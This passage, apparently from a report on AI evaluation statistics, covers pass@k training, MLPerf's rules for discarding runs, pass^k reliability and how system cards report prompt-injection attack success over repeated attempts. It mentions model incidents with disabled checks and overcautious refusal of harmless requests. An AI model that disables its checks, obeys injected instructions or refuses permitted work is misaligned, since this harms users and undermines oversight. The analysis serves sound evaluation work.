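| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 61.9 |
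| Gemma 2 9B, coding | 37.7 | 61.0 | 35.8 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4 | 72.8 | 63.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, easy ARC-AGI puzzles | 2.0 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, easy ARC-AGI puzzles | 3.3 | 8.0 | 29.7 | 43.1 |

In mathematics and coding, training for pass@8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8 points. A developer ranked on pass@16 would choose this training, but customers who take the first answer would get a slightly worse model. On the puzzles, where ordinary training had stalled, both scores rose sharply. Walder and Karkhanis think rewarding groups of answers helped the models explore enough to find solutions to learn from.

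An example in their paper shows how a larger $k$ encourages risk. The model chooses where to aim, and each result lands randomly around that point. Results closer to 1 score higher, but anything above 1 scores nothing. With one attempt, the best aim is a safe distance below 1. With several, the best aim is closer to 1, because overshooting matters little as long as one attempt lands just below it. Contest theory predicts the same variance-seeking, but here it results from the training algorithm rather than a contestant's choice.

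The loss in pass@1 is avoidable. When Walder and Karkhanis trained for pass@8 during the first 1,500 steps and for pass@1 afterwards, the final model kept its first-attempt accuracy and still did better when given several attempts. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained open models and an internal ByteDance model in the same order. The table gives pass@1 followed by pass@k.

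| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, puzzles | Qwen2.5 32B, puzzles | ByteDance model, questions with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 / 10.1 | 10.9 / 21.6 | 62.9 / 76.4 |
| For pass@1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 63.7 / 78.9 |
| For pass@k | 17.9 / 29.8 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 63.0 / 80.0 |
| For pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8 / 40.6 | 46.8 / 57.9 | 64.4 / 80.7 |

Training on pass@k and then on pass@1 gave the best results for all three models, but the gains were small for the two stronger ones. Much of the 7B model's improvement came from code-breaking puzzles, on which its pass@1 rose from 14% to 97% in the second stage. Some of the benefit may come from the additional training. In these experiments, pass@k training mainly served to make models explore before they were trained to answer well the first time. A developer who wanted only a higher pass@k score could use the same technique.

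Optimising a score directly is not always the best way to raise it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines pass@k scores for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, weighting each by 1/k. The resulting marginal weight on each task is $1/p$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the task in one attempt. This still favours hard tasks but never falls below 1. In the paper's experiments, this method achieved a higher pass@16 than Walder and Karkhanis's method trained for pass@16, and a higher pass@1 than ordinary training.

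### Why pass@1 can fall

Training a model to raise either pass@1 or pass@k can lower the other, even though improving its chance of solving a single task raises both for that task. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, attribute the conflict to all tasks sharing the same model, so a change that helps with one problem can hurt with another.

Suppose a model solves a hard task on 5% of attempts and an easy one on 90%, and a training step would change these rates to 10% and 80%. Average pass@1 would fall from 47.5% to 45%. Average pass@8 would rise from 67% to 78%, because the model's chance of solving the hard task at least once in eight attempts would rise by 23 points, and it would still be almost certain to solve the easy one. A developer training for pass@8 would therefore keep a step that lowers pass@1.

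Barakat and colleagues trained a small mathematics model for pass@8 in five separate runs and tested it on 500 new problems. On average, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, and pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. They also compared the directions in which training for pass@8 and training for pass@1 would change the model. The directions agreed slightly at the start but conflicted at the first check, after 125 steps, and at the end.

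Pass@1 and pass@$k$ can conflict when progress on hard tasks harms performance on easy ones. Otherwise, both scores can rise, as they did on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Barakat and colleagues recommend checking for this interference before training and being cautious with large values of $k$, which give hard tasks more weight. These precautions matter most for products that get only one attempt at an answer.

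### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers have used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter original model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

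A simplified example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the trained one has a 60% chance on four-fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest. The trained model leads by 48% to 5% on the first attempt. The original overtakes it at 32 attempts and eventually solves almost everything, while the trained model never exceeds 80%. A leaderboard based on pass@256 would rank the original model first, although most users would prefer the trained one.

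Yue and colleagues observed this trade-off during training. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell. They also found that the original model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that training mostly selected from solutions the original model could already produce. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions raised the small model's scores at every number of attempts.

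*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29. However, the problems were not especially hard for it, because each attempt with random sampling had an average 23.5% chance of success. It had failed them when it chose the most likely token at every step. The paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

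Agents may be different, because they can gather information as they work. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first find the director's name and then search for the nationality, and repeating the first search doesn't help. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (April 2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore propose PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, with up to $T$ rounds of tool use per attempt.

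They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 200 search questions and tested it on 100 questions that needed two linked searches. With 64 attempts and up to five searches in each, the trained model solved 81 questions and the original solved 77. On the first attempt, the trained model solved 33.5% and the original solved 36.3%. The trained model's advantage appeared only with more attempts, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. On mathematics problems without tools, both models solved 84 out of 100.

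Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent can do, but their evidence is weak. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. The original model may also be able to solve questions it failed 64 times, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail 64 times in a row more than half the time. Zhai and colleagues themselves explain the improvement as a shift towards strategies that the original model already used occasionally.

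The comparison of training methods is more convincing. Another copy of the model learned from expert solutions to the same 200 questions and solved only 73 of the test questions. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this copy didn't, and the copy solved one that the other model didn't. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. On these questions, the model kept a wider range of search strategies when it learned from its own attempts than when it imitated experts.

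The two sides may disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that a model learns a new action only after that action has succeeded in enough groups of training attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a particular solution and the model makes eight attempts each time it sees the problem, fewer than 1% of those groups will include a success. Training that made the model produce this solution reliably would not expand the set of problems it could ever solve, but for a user it would be a new ability.

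### What a large k can show

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Among 25 school mathematics problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. The same was true of five of the six clear cases among the hardest AIME problems. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of their result. In coding, a wrong program is less likely to pass a thorough set of tests by luck.

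*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits $k$, the number of attempts per problem, to 32 because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to produce the right answer and make it harder to tell models apart. But a smaller $k$ misses rare solutions. Even 256 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.2% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level.

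*Beyond Pass@k* (2025), a different paper from Jiang and colleagues', points out that as $k$ grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model has any chance of success. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves with at least a chosen probability τ. In the earlier example, the generalist covers every task at a threshold of 20% and none at 80%, while the specialist covers half at both. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, where the weight is again $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$, so pass@k with a large $k$ mostly measures performance at very low thresholds.

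*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends the simpler remedy of publishing the scores for 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts together, much as Card and colleagues proposed for training runs.

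## MLPerf Training and the rule that discards extreme runs

Pass@k ignores a system's failures as long as one attempt succeeds, whereas MLPerf Training discards both the best and the worst runs. Chip makers and cloud companies use this benchmark to show how quickly their systems train AI models. Its score is a time, so lower is better. Koparkar (2026), of NVIDIA, reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that the company had the best result on every test in the round of 16 November 2026.

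### How MLPerf times a training run

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the original design. The organisers fix a dataset, a model and a quality target, such as 74.9% accuracy at classifying images. The clock starts when the system first touches the data and stops when the model reaches the target. Counting the examples a system processes per second would be simpler, but a company could raise that number by using larger batches, which would make the model need more passes through the data to reach the target. The image classifier needed about 64 passes with batches of 4,000 images and more than 80 with batches of 16,000.

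Because training times vary from run to run, MLPerf requires a fixed number of runs, drops the fastest and the slowest, and averages the rest. In the first two rounds, companies had to complete five runs for vision tasks and ten for everything else. Mattson and colleagues chose these numbers so that 90% of entries from the same system would fall within 5% of each other for vision and within 10% for other tasks. In *MLPerf Training*, MLCommons, the consortium that now runs the benchmark, estimates that averaging still leaves an error of very roughly 2.5% either way on imaging tests and 5% on the others.

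The number of runs now depends on how much a test's results vary, how much each run costs and how likely training is to reach the target. MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for people who build the tests, gives the run counts below, with data from version 5.1. The last column shows the standard deviation of the amount of training needed to reach the target, as a percentage of the average, at different batch sizes.

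| Test | Required runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model | 3 | 3–4% |
| RetinaNet, which finds objects in pictures | 5 | 0–9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model | 10 | 3–7% |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 10 | 8–10% |

The other tests in the guide also require ten runs. The minimums ranged more widely in earlier rounds. For version 3.0, Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction* lists minimums from 3 runs for GPT-3 to 40 for a medical imaging test, whose results varied a lot because its dataset was small.

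With three runs, dropping the fastest and slowest leaves only the middle one, so the score is the median. A system that takes 7.0, 7.2 and 9.5 minutes scores 7.2, and it would still score 7.2 if the slowest run had taken an hour.

### Dropping both ends or only the worst

Dropping only the worst result would give companies a reason to prefer erratic systems. Suppose higher scores are better and an entry's $n$ results follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The results add up to $n\mu$ on average, and the lowest of them averages $\mu-m_n\sigma$, where $m_n$ is the multiplier from the best-of-n formula. After removing the lowest, the expected average is

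$$\frac{n\mu-(\mu-m_n\sigma)}{n-1}=\mu+\frac{m_n}{n-1}\,\sigma.$$

For five runs, the bonus is 1.16/4, or about 0.29 standard deviations. The table applies it to the steady system (average 70, spread 1) and the volatile one (average 68, spread 4).

| Runs | Bonus, in standard deviations | Steady, drop-worst | Volatile, drop-worst | Steady, drop both ends | Volatile, drop both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
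| 2 | 0.56 | 70.6 | 70.3 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.42 | 70.4 | 69.7 | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 70.3 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 70.2 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 68.0 |

The steady system stays ahead under drop-worst but would fall behind under best-of-5. The volatile system needs to gain two-thirds of a standard deviation to catch up. Dropping one result never adds that much, but dropping more can. For example, averaging the best five of ten runs adds 0.74 standard deviations, which would put the volatile system ahead by 71.0 to 70.7.

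When a company drops its best result and its worst, the two effects on its expected score cancel out. The expected score then equals the true average no matter how much the results vary, so the company can't raise it by making its results more variable.

That only works if the results are symmetrical, and training times may not be. A run can take far longer than usual, but it can't be faster than the hardware allows. Suppose a system takes 10 minutes in nine runs out of ten and 20 minutes in the tenth, for an average of 11. Over five runs, the MLPerf rule gives it an expected score of 10.3 minutes, and dropping only the slowest run would give 10.2 minutes. Discarding the fastest run does little to offset discarding the slowest, because the fastest was probably an ordinary 10-minute run. A rival system that always takes 10.5 minutes is faster on average but would lose about 92% of the time.

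### How the rule can hide rare failures

Neither Mattson and colleagues nor MLCommons' summary of the rule explains how to count a run that never reaches the target. *MLPerf HPC* (2021), a paper on a sister suite for scientific computing, requires a set number of runs "to convergence", meaning until the model reaches the target. Taken literally, this would let a company discard and replace any number of failed runs. It seems more natural to treat a failed run as the slowest, since it never reaches the target. The rule would then drop one failed run from the score, but a second would make the average time infinite.

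Even on that stricter reading, the rule usually hides an occasional failure. If each run independently has a 10% chance of failing, a set of five runs has no failures 59% of the time and exactly one 33% of the time, so the company gets a normal-looking score about 92% of the time.

| Chance that a run fails | At most one failure in 3 runs | In 5 runs | In 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
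| 10% | 97% | 92% | 74% |
| 30% | 78% | 53% | 15% |

The protection is weakest for tests with three runs, which are also the most expensive to repeat. If 10% of runs fail, a customer who restarts after every failure would need an average of 1.11 runs per finished model. If failed runs take as long as successful ones, that adds 11% to the cost, which is more than the error MLCommons gives for its scores.

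A very low failure rate per run can matter too, because benchmark runs are short. Microsoft Azure reached the Llama 3.1 405B target in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 chips in the version 6.0 round, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. Suppose a similar system had a hardware fault in 1% of such runs. Its three-run score would almost never show the problem, but a job lasting a month would stop about 60 times, or once every 12 hours. Engineers can save progress and restart, so a fault need not ruin the job, but a buyer would still want to know about the faults.

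At these sample sizes, keeping every run in the score would help only a little in measuring reliability, which takes many more runs than measuring speed. At the 95% confidence level, five successes out of five are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, and ten out of ten with a rate of up to 26%.

### What stops companies from choosing their runs

The fixed count prevents a company from adding runs until the average looks good. Companies must also submit their code and the logs from all runs (Mattson, 2020). MLPerf publishes this material, and the logs record times, settings and the model's quality at regular intervals. An outsider can therefore calculate the average and spread of all runs, including the two that the score leaves out.

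The logs would not show complete sets of runs that a company never submitted. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 3% variation between runs, the median of three has a standard deviation of about 2%. A company that completed five sets and submitted the fastest would gain about 2.3% on average. That is a small gain for 15 very expensive runs, but the extra runs might be worthwhile on a cheap test with more variation.

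MLPerf also checks for training that reaches the target suspiciously quickly. Before a round, a test's developers run a standard version of it at three or more batch sizes, with at least twice as many seeds as companies will have to use. The results, called reference convergence points, show how much training a model normally needs. Dell describes them as a lower limit that a valid entry must not go below. MLCommons' summary instead describes an adjustment for entries that need fewer passes through the data than the reference with the same settings, which raises their time to match the expected number of passes. For example, if the reference needs 20 passes, an entry that needs 18 passes and 9 minutes would score 10 minutes. An entry that needs 22 passes gets no adjustment. Companies then gain nothing from lucky runs but still lose time on unlucky ones, which gives them a reason to reduce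 the variation.

The choice of target removes some of the luck in advance. Quality varies most between runs early in training, when the model is improving fastest. Late in training the model barely improves, so a tiny difference in quality can mean a long delay in reaching the target. MLCommons therefore advises test builders to set the target just after improvement starts to slow. They must also check that the standard version reaches the target with every seed they try, usually between 10 and 100. A standard version that misses the target in 10% of runs would still pass this check 35% of the time with 10 seeds, but almost never with 100. A company's own system can also miss the target for reasons that don't affect the standard version.

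Even the timing of quality checks matters, because a run that just misses the target has to continue until the next check. In the GPT-3 test, with 14 checks per run, each miss would have added 7% to the training time. The organisers chose 24 checks, which cut the added time to 4% but raised checking's share of the total from 5% to about 8%.

Under the rules MLPerf used around version 4.0, every company then had to review at least one competitor's entry and could object to any entry. The companies settled disputes by discussion or by a vote, in which each had one vote, even on its own entry. Mattson and colleagues write that a company can also copy a rival's training settings during the review and submit a new result. This reduces the advantage of companies that can afford to try hundreds of settings over those that can afford only a few.

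Peer review leaves room for selective reporting. The same rules gave companies a summary of everyone's results on submission day and let them withdraw some or all of their own almost three weeks later, so a company could see that it had lost and remove the result before the public saw it. Companies can also skip tests. Mattson and colleagues give this as one reason for not publishing an overall score, and note that some chips suit only certain uses. According to Koparkar, only NVIDIA's platform had results on every test in the November 2026 round. A rival's missing result could mean a poor time, an unsuitable chip or a decision to save money.

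### AlgoPerf's best trial and median

AlgoPerf, another MLCommons benchmark, compares training algorithms, the procedures that adjust a model as it learns. Even a good algorithm may never reach the target if its settings are bad, and MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes two ways of handling this. Under "external tuning", the tester tries several settings in parallel and stops when one reaches the target, so the fastest trial counts. Under "self-tuning", the algorithm has to find its own settings within the time of a single run.

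The tester repeats the whole procedure, and each repetition is called a study. The score for a task is the median of the fastest times from each study. If the fastest trials in three studies take 40, 42 and 55 minutes, the score is 42. It would still be 42 if no trial in the third study had succeeded.

Taking the best trial within each study allows far more failed trials than MLPerf's rule does. Suppose only 40% of an algorithm's trials reach the target. With five trials in each of three studies, at least two studies would contain a success about 98% of the time, giving the algorithm a finite median score. With one trial per study, that would happen only 35% of the time. Customers who can run five trials at once can also use the best one, and the median prevents one lucky study from deciding the score.

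If an algorithm's median run on a task fails, the algorithm gets an infinite time for that task, so the failure stays in the results. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of the first AlgoPerf competition, reports that infinite times occurred fairly often. One cause was a rule that gave an infinite time to any algorithm more than four times slower than the fastest valid one. That rule affected about 7% of scores under external tuning and 5% under self-tuning. On one task, a single very fast entry pushed many others over the limit, so an infinite time can mean only that an algorithm was slow compared with an unusually fast rival.

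### Failed runs in research papers

Researchers often decide for themselves how to handle failed runs, and may not mention them in the paper. Suppose a researcher trains 20 models with a new method. Sixteen average 75 points, but the other four diverge (training becomes unstable) and score 10, which brings the overall average down to 62. An older method averages 70 and never fails. The new method leads by 5 points if the researcher deletes the four runs as crashes, but trails by 8 if they are included. Deleting them hides bad results, as reporting only the top seeds does, but the researcher may sincerely believe that the deleted runs were invalid.

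Some runs are invalid for reasons unrelated to the method, such as a power cut, and discarding and repeating them should not bias the average. Running out of memory is harder to classify, because the machine may have been busy with other work or the method may need more memory than its rival. A researcher who decides which runs are invalid after seeing the scores can easily find a technical excuse for a bad run and never look for one in a good run. Restarting crashed runs of the new method while counting the old method's crashes as failures also biases the comparison.

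*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) advises researchers to choose their test conditions before seeing any results and to report all of them, including those where the new method does not win. Failed runs need the same treatment. A researcher could decide in advance to replace a run only if the fault would have stopped any program on that machine, and apply this rule to every method compared. The paper would then report how many runs were started, replaced, failed and finished for each method. In the example, a reader who knows that 4 of the 20 runs diverged can see both the 75 and the 62. Someone who can detect a diverging run early and restart it easily may still prefer the new method, but someone who can do only one run probably should not.

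## Safety and reliability tests that count repeated failures

MLPerf can discard a company's slowest run because a buyer who gets such a run loses only time. In a safety test, discarding the worst result would hide the one readers most need to see. If an agent sends money to the wrong account on one attempt in a hundred, the 99 correct payments do not undo the loss. Safety testers therefore often use worst-of-$k$, which counts a test as failed if any of $k$ attempts causes harm.

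The chance of at least one harm in $k$ independent attempts follows the same formula as pass@k, $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is now the chance of harm per attempt instead of success. A failure rate of 1% per attempt gives a 9.6% chance of harm over 10 attempts and 63% over 100. A developer benefits from as many attempts as possible under pass@k, but looks best with a single attempt under a worst-of-k safety score. An average safety score of 99% over many attempts can also mislead, because a customer who uses the system 100 times will probably see a failure.

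### When failures come together

The figures of 9.6% and 63% apply when attempts fail independently. In practice, a system may fail repeatedly on some tasks and never on others. Each system in this table fails on 1% of attempts overall, and the table shows its chance of at least one failure on a randomly chosen task.

| System | 1 attempt | 10 attempts at the task | 100 attempts at the task |
|---|---|---|---|
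| 1% chance of failure on every task | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% chance on a tenth of tasks, none on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| Certain failure on 1% of tasks | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The third system looks safest after 100 attempts, but only because its failures all fall on the same few tasks. A customer who needs one of those tasks will see it fail every time. The advantage also disappears when the tasks vary, because each of these systems has a 63% chance of failing at least once on 100 different tasks drawn at random. Testers who want to predict failures in use therefore need many tasks as well as many attempts at each.

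A single cause can also produce failures across many tasks or customers at once. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a flaw may go unnoticed for months and then affect thousands of users on the same day. The average failure rate does not show this risk, nor does a test that never triggers the cause.

### pass^k as a measure of reliability

Pass^k applies the same strictness to ordinary work by requiring every attempt to succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which must handle similar requests correctly for many people. In the benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants to return an item or change a flight. The agent must follow a written company policy while using tools that read and change a database, and software compares the final database with the correct one.

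If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts that contain no failure. Seven successes in ten attempts give 47% for $k=2$ and 8% for $k=5$.

The best model in the 2024 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 61% of the retail tasks on an average attempt, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

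Some repeated failures come from errors in the benchmark, since an agent can never pass a task with a wrong answer key. Reviewers later found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on only the other 26, along with 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Each model attempted each task five times. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

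Their measure of consistency for a task is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it solves the task in all five of five attempts, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. Their overall reliability score combines consistency with how well agents handled reworded instructions and technical faults, and how well agents' stated confidence matched their results. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than this overall score, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

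Rabanser and colleagues wanted a consistency measure that did not depend on ability, so an agent that fails all five attempts also scores 1, whereas pass^k gives it zero. Readers therefore have to look at accuracy as well as consistency.

Repeating a task under identical conditions can also miss failures that a different user would cause. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) tested a customer-support agent with simulated users of different personalities. On one task, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with one kind of user and 100% with another, but they ran only 19 conversations, so chance could easily explain the gap. They also restarted tasks from saved midpoints. From the least promising midpoint, the agent succeeded 37.5% of the time, even with nobody interfering.

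### Separating hard tasks from unlucky attempts

The November 2026 framework by Milletarì and Kundu groups results into three levels: scenarios such as retail or banking, tasks within each scenario, and attempts at each task. The tester averages the attempts to get a success rate for each task, averages those rates within each scenario, and then averages across scenarios. At each step, the variance formula given earlier separates random variation between attempts from real differences between tasks.

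In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points. For a customer with different tasks, the correct figure was 7.3 points, nearly three times as large, because 20 attempts at one task provide little evidence about other tasks. Random variation between attempts at the same task contributed only 2.0 points, so even unlimited attempts at the same tasks would leave an error of about 7.1. The 2.0 figure is the right one for a reader interested only in those 20 tasks.

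Pass^k is harder to estimate than an average. For a task with a true success rate of $p$, Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the estimate as

$$\sum_{r=1}^{k} w_r\left(p^{2k-r}-p^{2k}\right),$$

where $w_r$ is the chance that two groups of $k$ attempts, drawn at random from the same $n$, have exactly $r$ attempts in common. Groups that overlap share their luck. With more attempts to draw from, they overlap less and the estimate becomes steadier. The next table applies the formula to tasks that an agent solves 90% of the time, for which the true pass^5 is 59%.

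| Attempts at each task | Standard error for one task | Standard error for the average of 100 such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49 points | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 33 points | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 23 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 1.0 points |

With five attempts, the estimate for a single task can only be 0 or 100%, so it provides almost no information about that task. The average over 100 tasks is usable, but two agents would have to differ by about 14 percentage points before the gap clearly exceeded chance variation between attempts. The last column doesn't account for chance variation in which tasks the benchmark contains.

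Raising the observed success rate to the power $k$ overstates an agent's reliability. With five attempts at each of these tasks, this shortcut would give 70% on average instead of 59%. For pass@k, the same kind of shortcut makes an agent look worse than it is. An agent that succeeds on every attempt gets an estimated standard error of zero, even though it could still fail. All these formulas assume independent attempts, so a server fault that spoils several attempts together would make the real error larger than the estimate.

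Milletarì and Kundu applied the framework to Qwen-3.8-27b, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks. Its average success rate rose in all five scenarios, by 4 to 15 points. Its pass@20 hardly changed but its pass^k improved, so training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve. Some tasks got worse despite the higher averages. In the banking scenario, which had the largest gain, the success rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28, though some of these changes were noise.

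### What recent system cards count

Developers publish safety results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release. Many cards cover prompt injection, in which a web page, email or other text contains instructions meant to make an agent act against its user. Attackers can easily try many times, so an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

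VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave success rates for different numbers of attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The attempts in these tests were far from independent. If each had had a separate 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% within eight attempts and passed 99% within 24. Instead, about a fifth of the tests still had no success after 200 attempts, evidently because some situations were much harder to exploit than others. The single-attempt rate alone would therefore have understated the danger from a persistent attacker, while a calculation that assumed independence would have overstated it.

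In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that result is still consistent with a success rate of up to 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At a rate of 1.5%, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

Cards also report rates per use. Anthropic reports incidents with disabled checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions (individual responses) of Claude Mythos 5.1. At a rate of 0.01%, a million completions would include about 100 such incidents. Estimating the total number of incidents also requires knowing how heavily customers use the model, which outsiders often don't.

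A third method is to score each attack route separately. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's June 2026 card for GPT-5.6 Sol gives a resistance score of 1.000 for connectors, which link the model to outside services, and 0.910 for function calling, which lets the model use software tools. The average would be 0.955, but an attacker can choose the weaker route, so 0.910 is a better guide to the risk.

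### The same kind of test in two cards

The headline prompt-injection figures in Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 cards are hard to compare. For Anthropic's June card on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Digital Applied (2026) gives an attack success rate of 0.41% in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The attacks adapted to the model's behaviour. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers results that OpenAI added to its card in August. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct chat attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker.

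The 0.41% could be the share of single attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, and which model looks safer depends on which it is. This table gives both figures as the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, assuming attempts are independent where a conversion is needed.

| Meaning of the 0.41% | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
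|---|---|---|
| Share of single attempts | 56% | 10% |
| Share of scenarios with any success in 200 attempts | 0.4% | 10% |

Anthropic's model looks more than five times as vulnerable under the first meaning and less than one-twentieth as vulnerable under the second. Compared with Anthropic's earlier model, the risk fell by four-fifths if the rates are per scenario, but if they are per attempt, a persistent attacker's chance of success fell only from 99% to 56%.

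Even if the unit were clear, the comparison would not be fair, because the tests differ. OpenAI's 0.05% is for attacks typed directly into a chat, and TechRepublic reports higher rates for attacks that reached the model through tools and outside content. Those attacks are closer to the ones in Anthropic's coding test.

OpenAI's September card describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can support such a claim about its own progress by testing both models with the same attacks and the same number of attempts, but a customer choosing between two developers needs a test that is shared by both.

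### Refusing everything

A system that refuses every request is useless, but it gets a perfect worst-of-k score for any $k$. Developers may be more tempted to build a model that refuses anything remotely suspicious, which would probably cause less harm but also frustrate many honest users.

A model can raise its safety score by refusing more requests, so the usual remedy is to publish a measure of usefulness next to that score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones, which a developer can't achieve simply by making a model refuse more. Testers should repeat the harmless requests too, because small refusal rates add up. If a model independently refuses 5% of them, a customer who makes 20 has a 64% chance of at least one refusal.

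Another approach counts an attempt as successful only if it is both useful and safe. The August 2026 paper *Beyond Pass@k* did this for three coding agents, with eight attempts at each of ten tasks. Code had to pass its tests and a scan for seven insecure patterns. The scan requirement changed none of the scores, partly because code with one insecure pattern could still pass the scan.

The paper's counting rule also weakens the safety condition. An agent gets credit if one attempt in five is good, so it could score well while writing insecure code in the other four.

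Combining usefulness and safety in a single average creates a similar problem. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent could behave well 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe the other 1%. Their separate safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and average severity, with an AI model judging severity. An agent that commits a violation of maximum severity (1.0) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits minor violations (0.25) in 4%, so readers need the rate and severity as well as the score.

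### How hard the testers try

A worst-of-k score depends on the testers' skill as well as on the system. Suppose an inexperienced tester causes a failure on 0.1% of attempts and an expert does so on 2%. Over 100 independent attempts, the same system would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once with the first tester and an 87% chance with the second. A developer that chooses its own testers could therefore improve its score by hiring less skilled ones.

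Testers can reduce this problem by fixing a budget in advance and applying it to every system they compare. The budget should cover the number of attempts, the time and computing power, what the testers know about the system, and whether they can adapt to its responses. It also has to include tests that the developer doesn't publish. For example, a system with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 attempts without a failure. If the developer runs the whole test three times and publishes only the best result, the chance of reporting no failures rises to 75%.

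A test with a fixed budget can become easier over time. Developers may train their models against a known automated attacker, while real attackers find new approaches. When testers improve their methods, they have to retest older models before comparing them with new ones.

### Choosing the number of attempts

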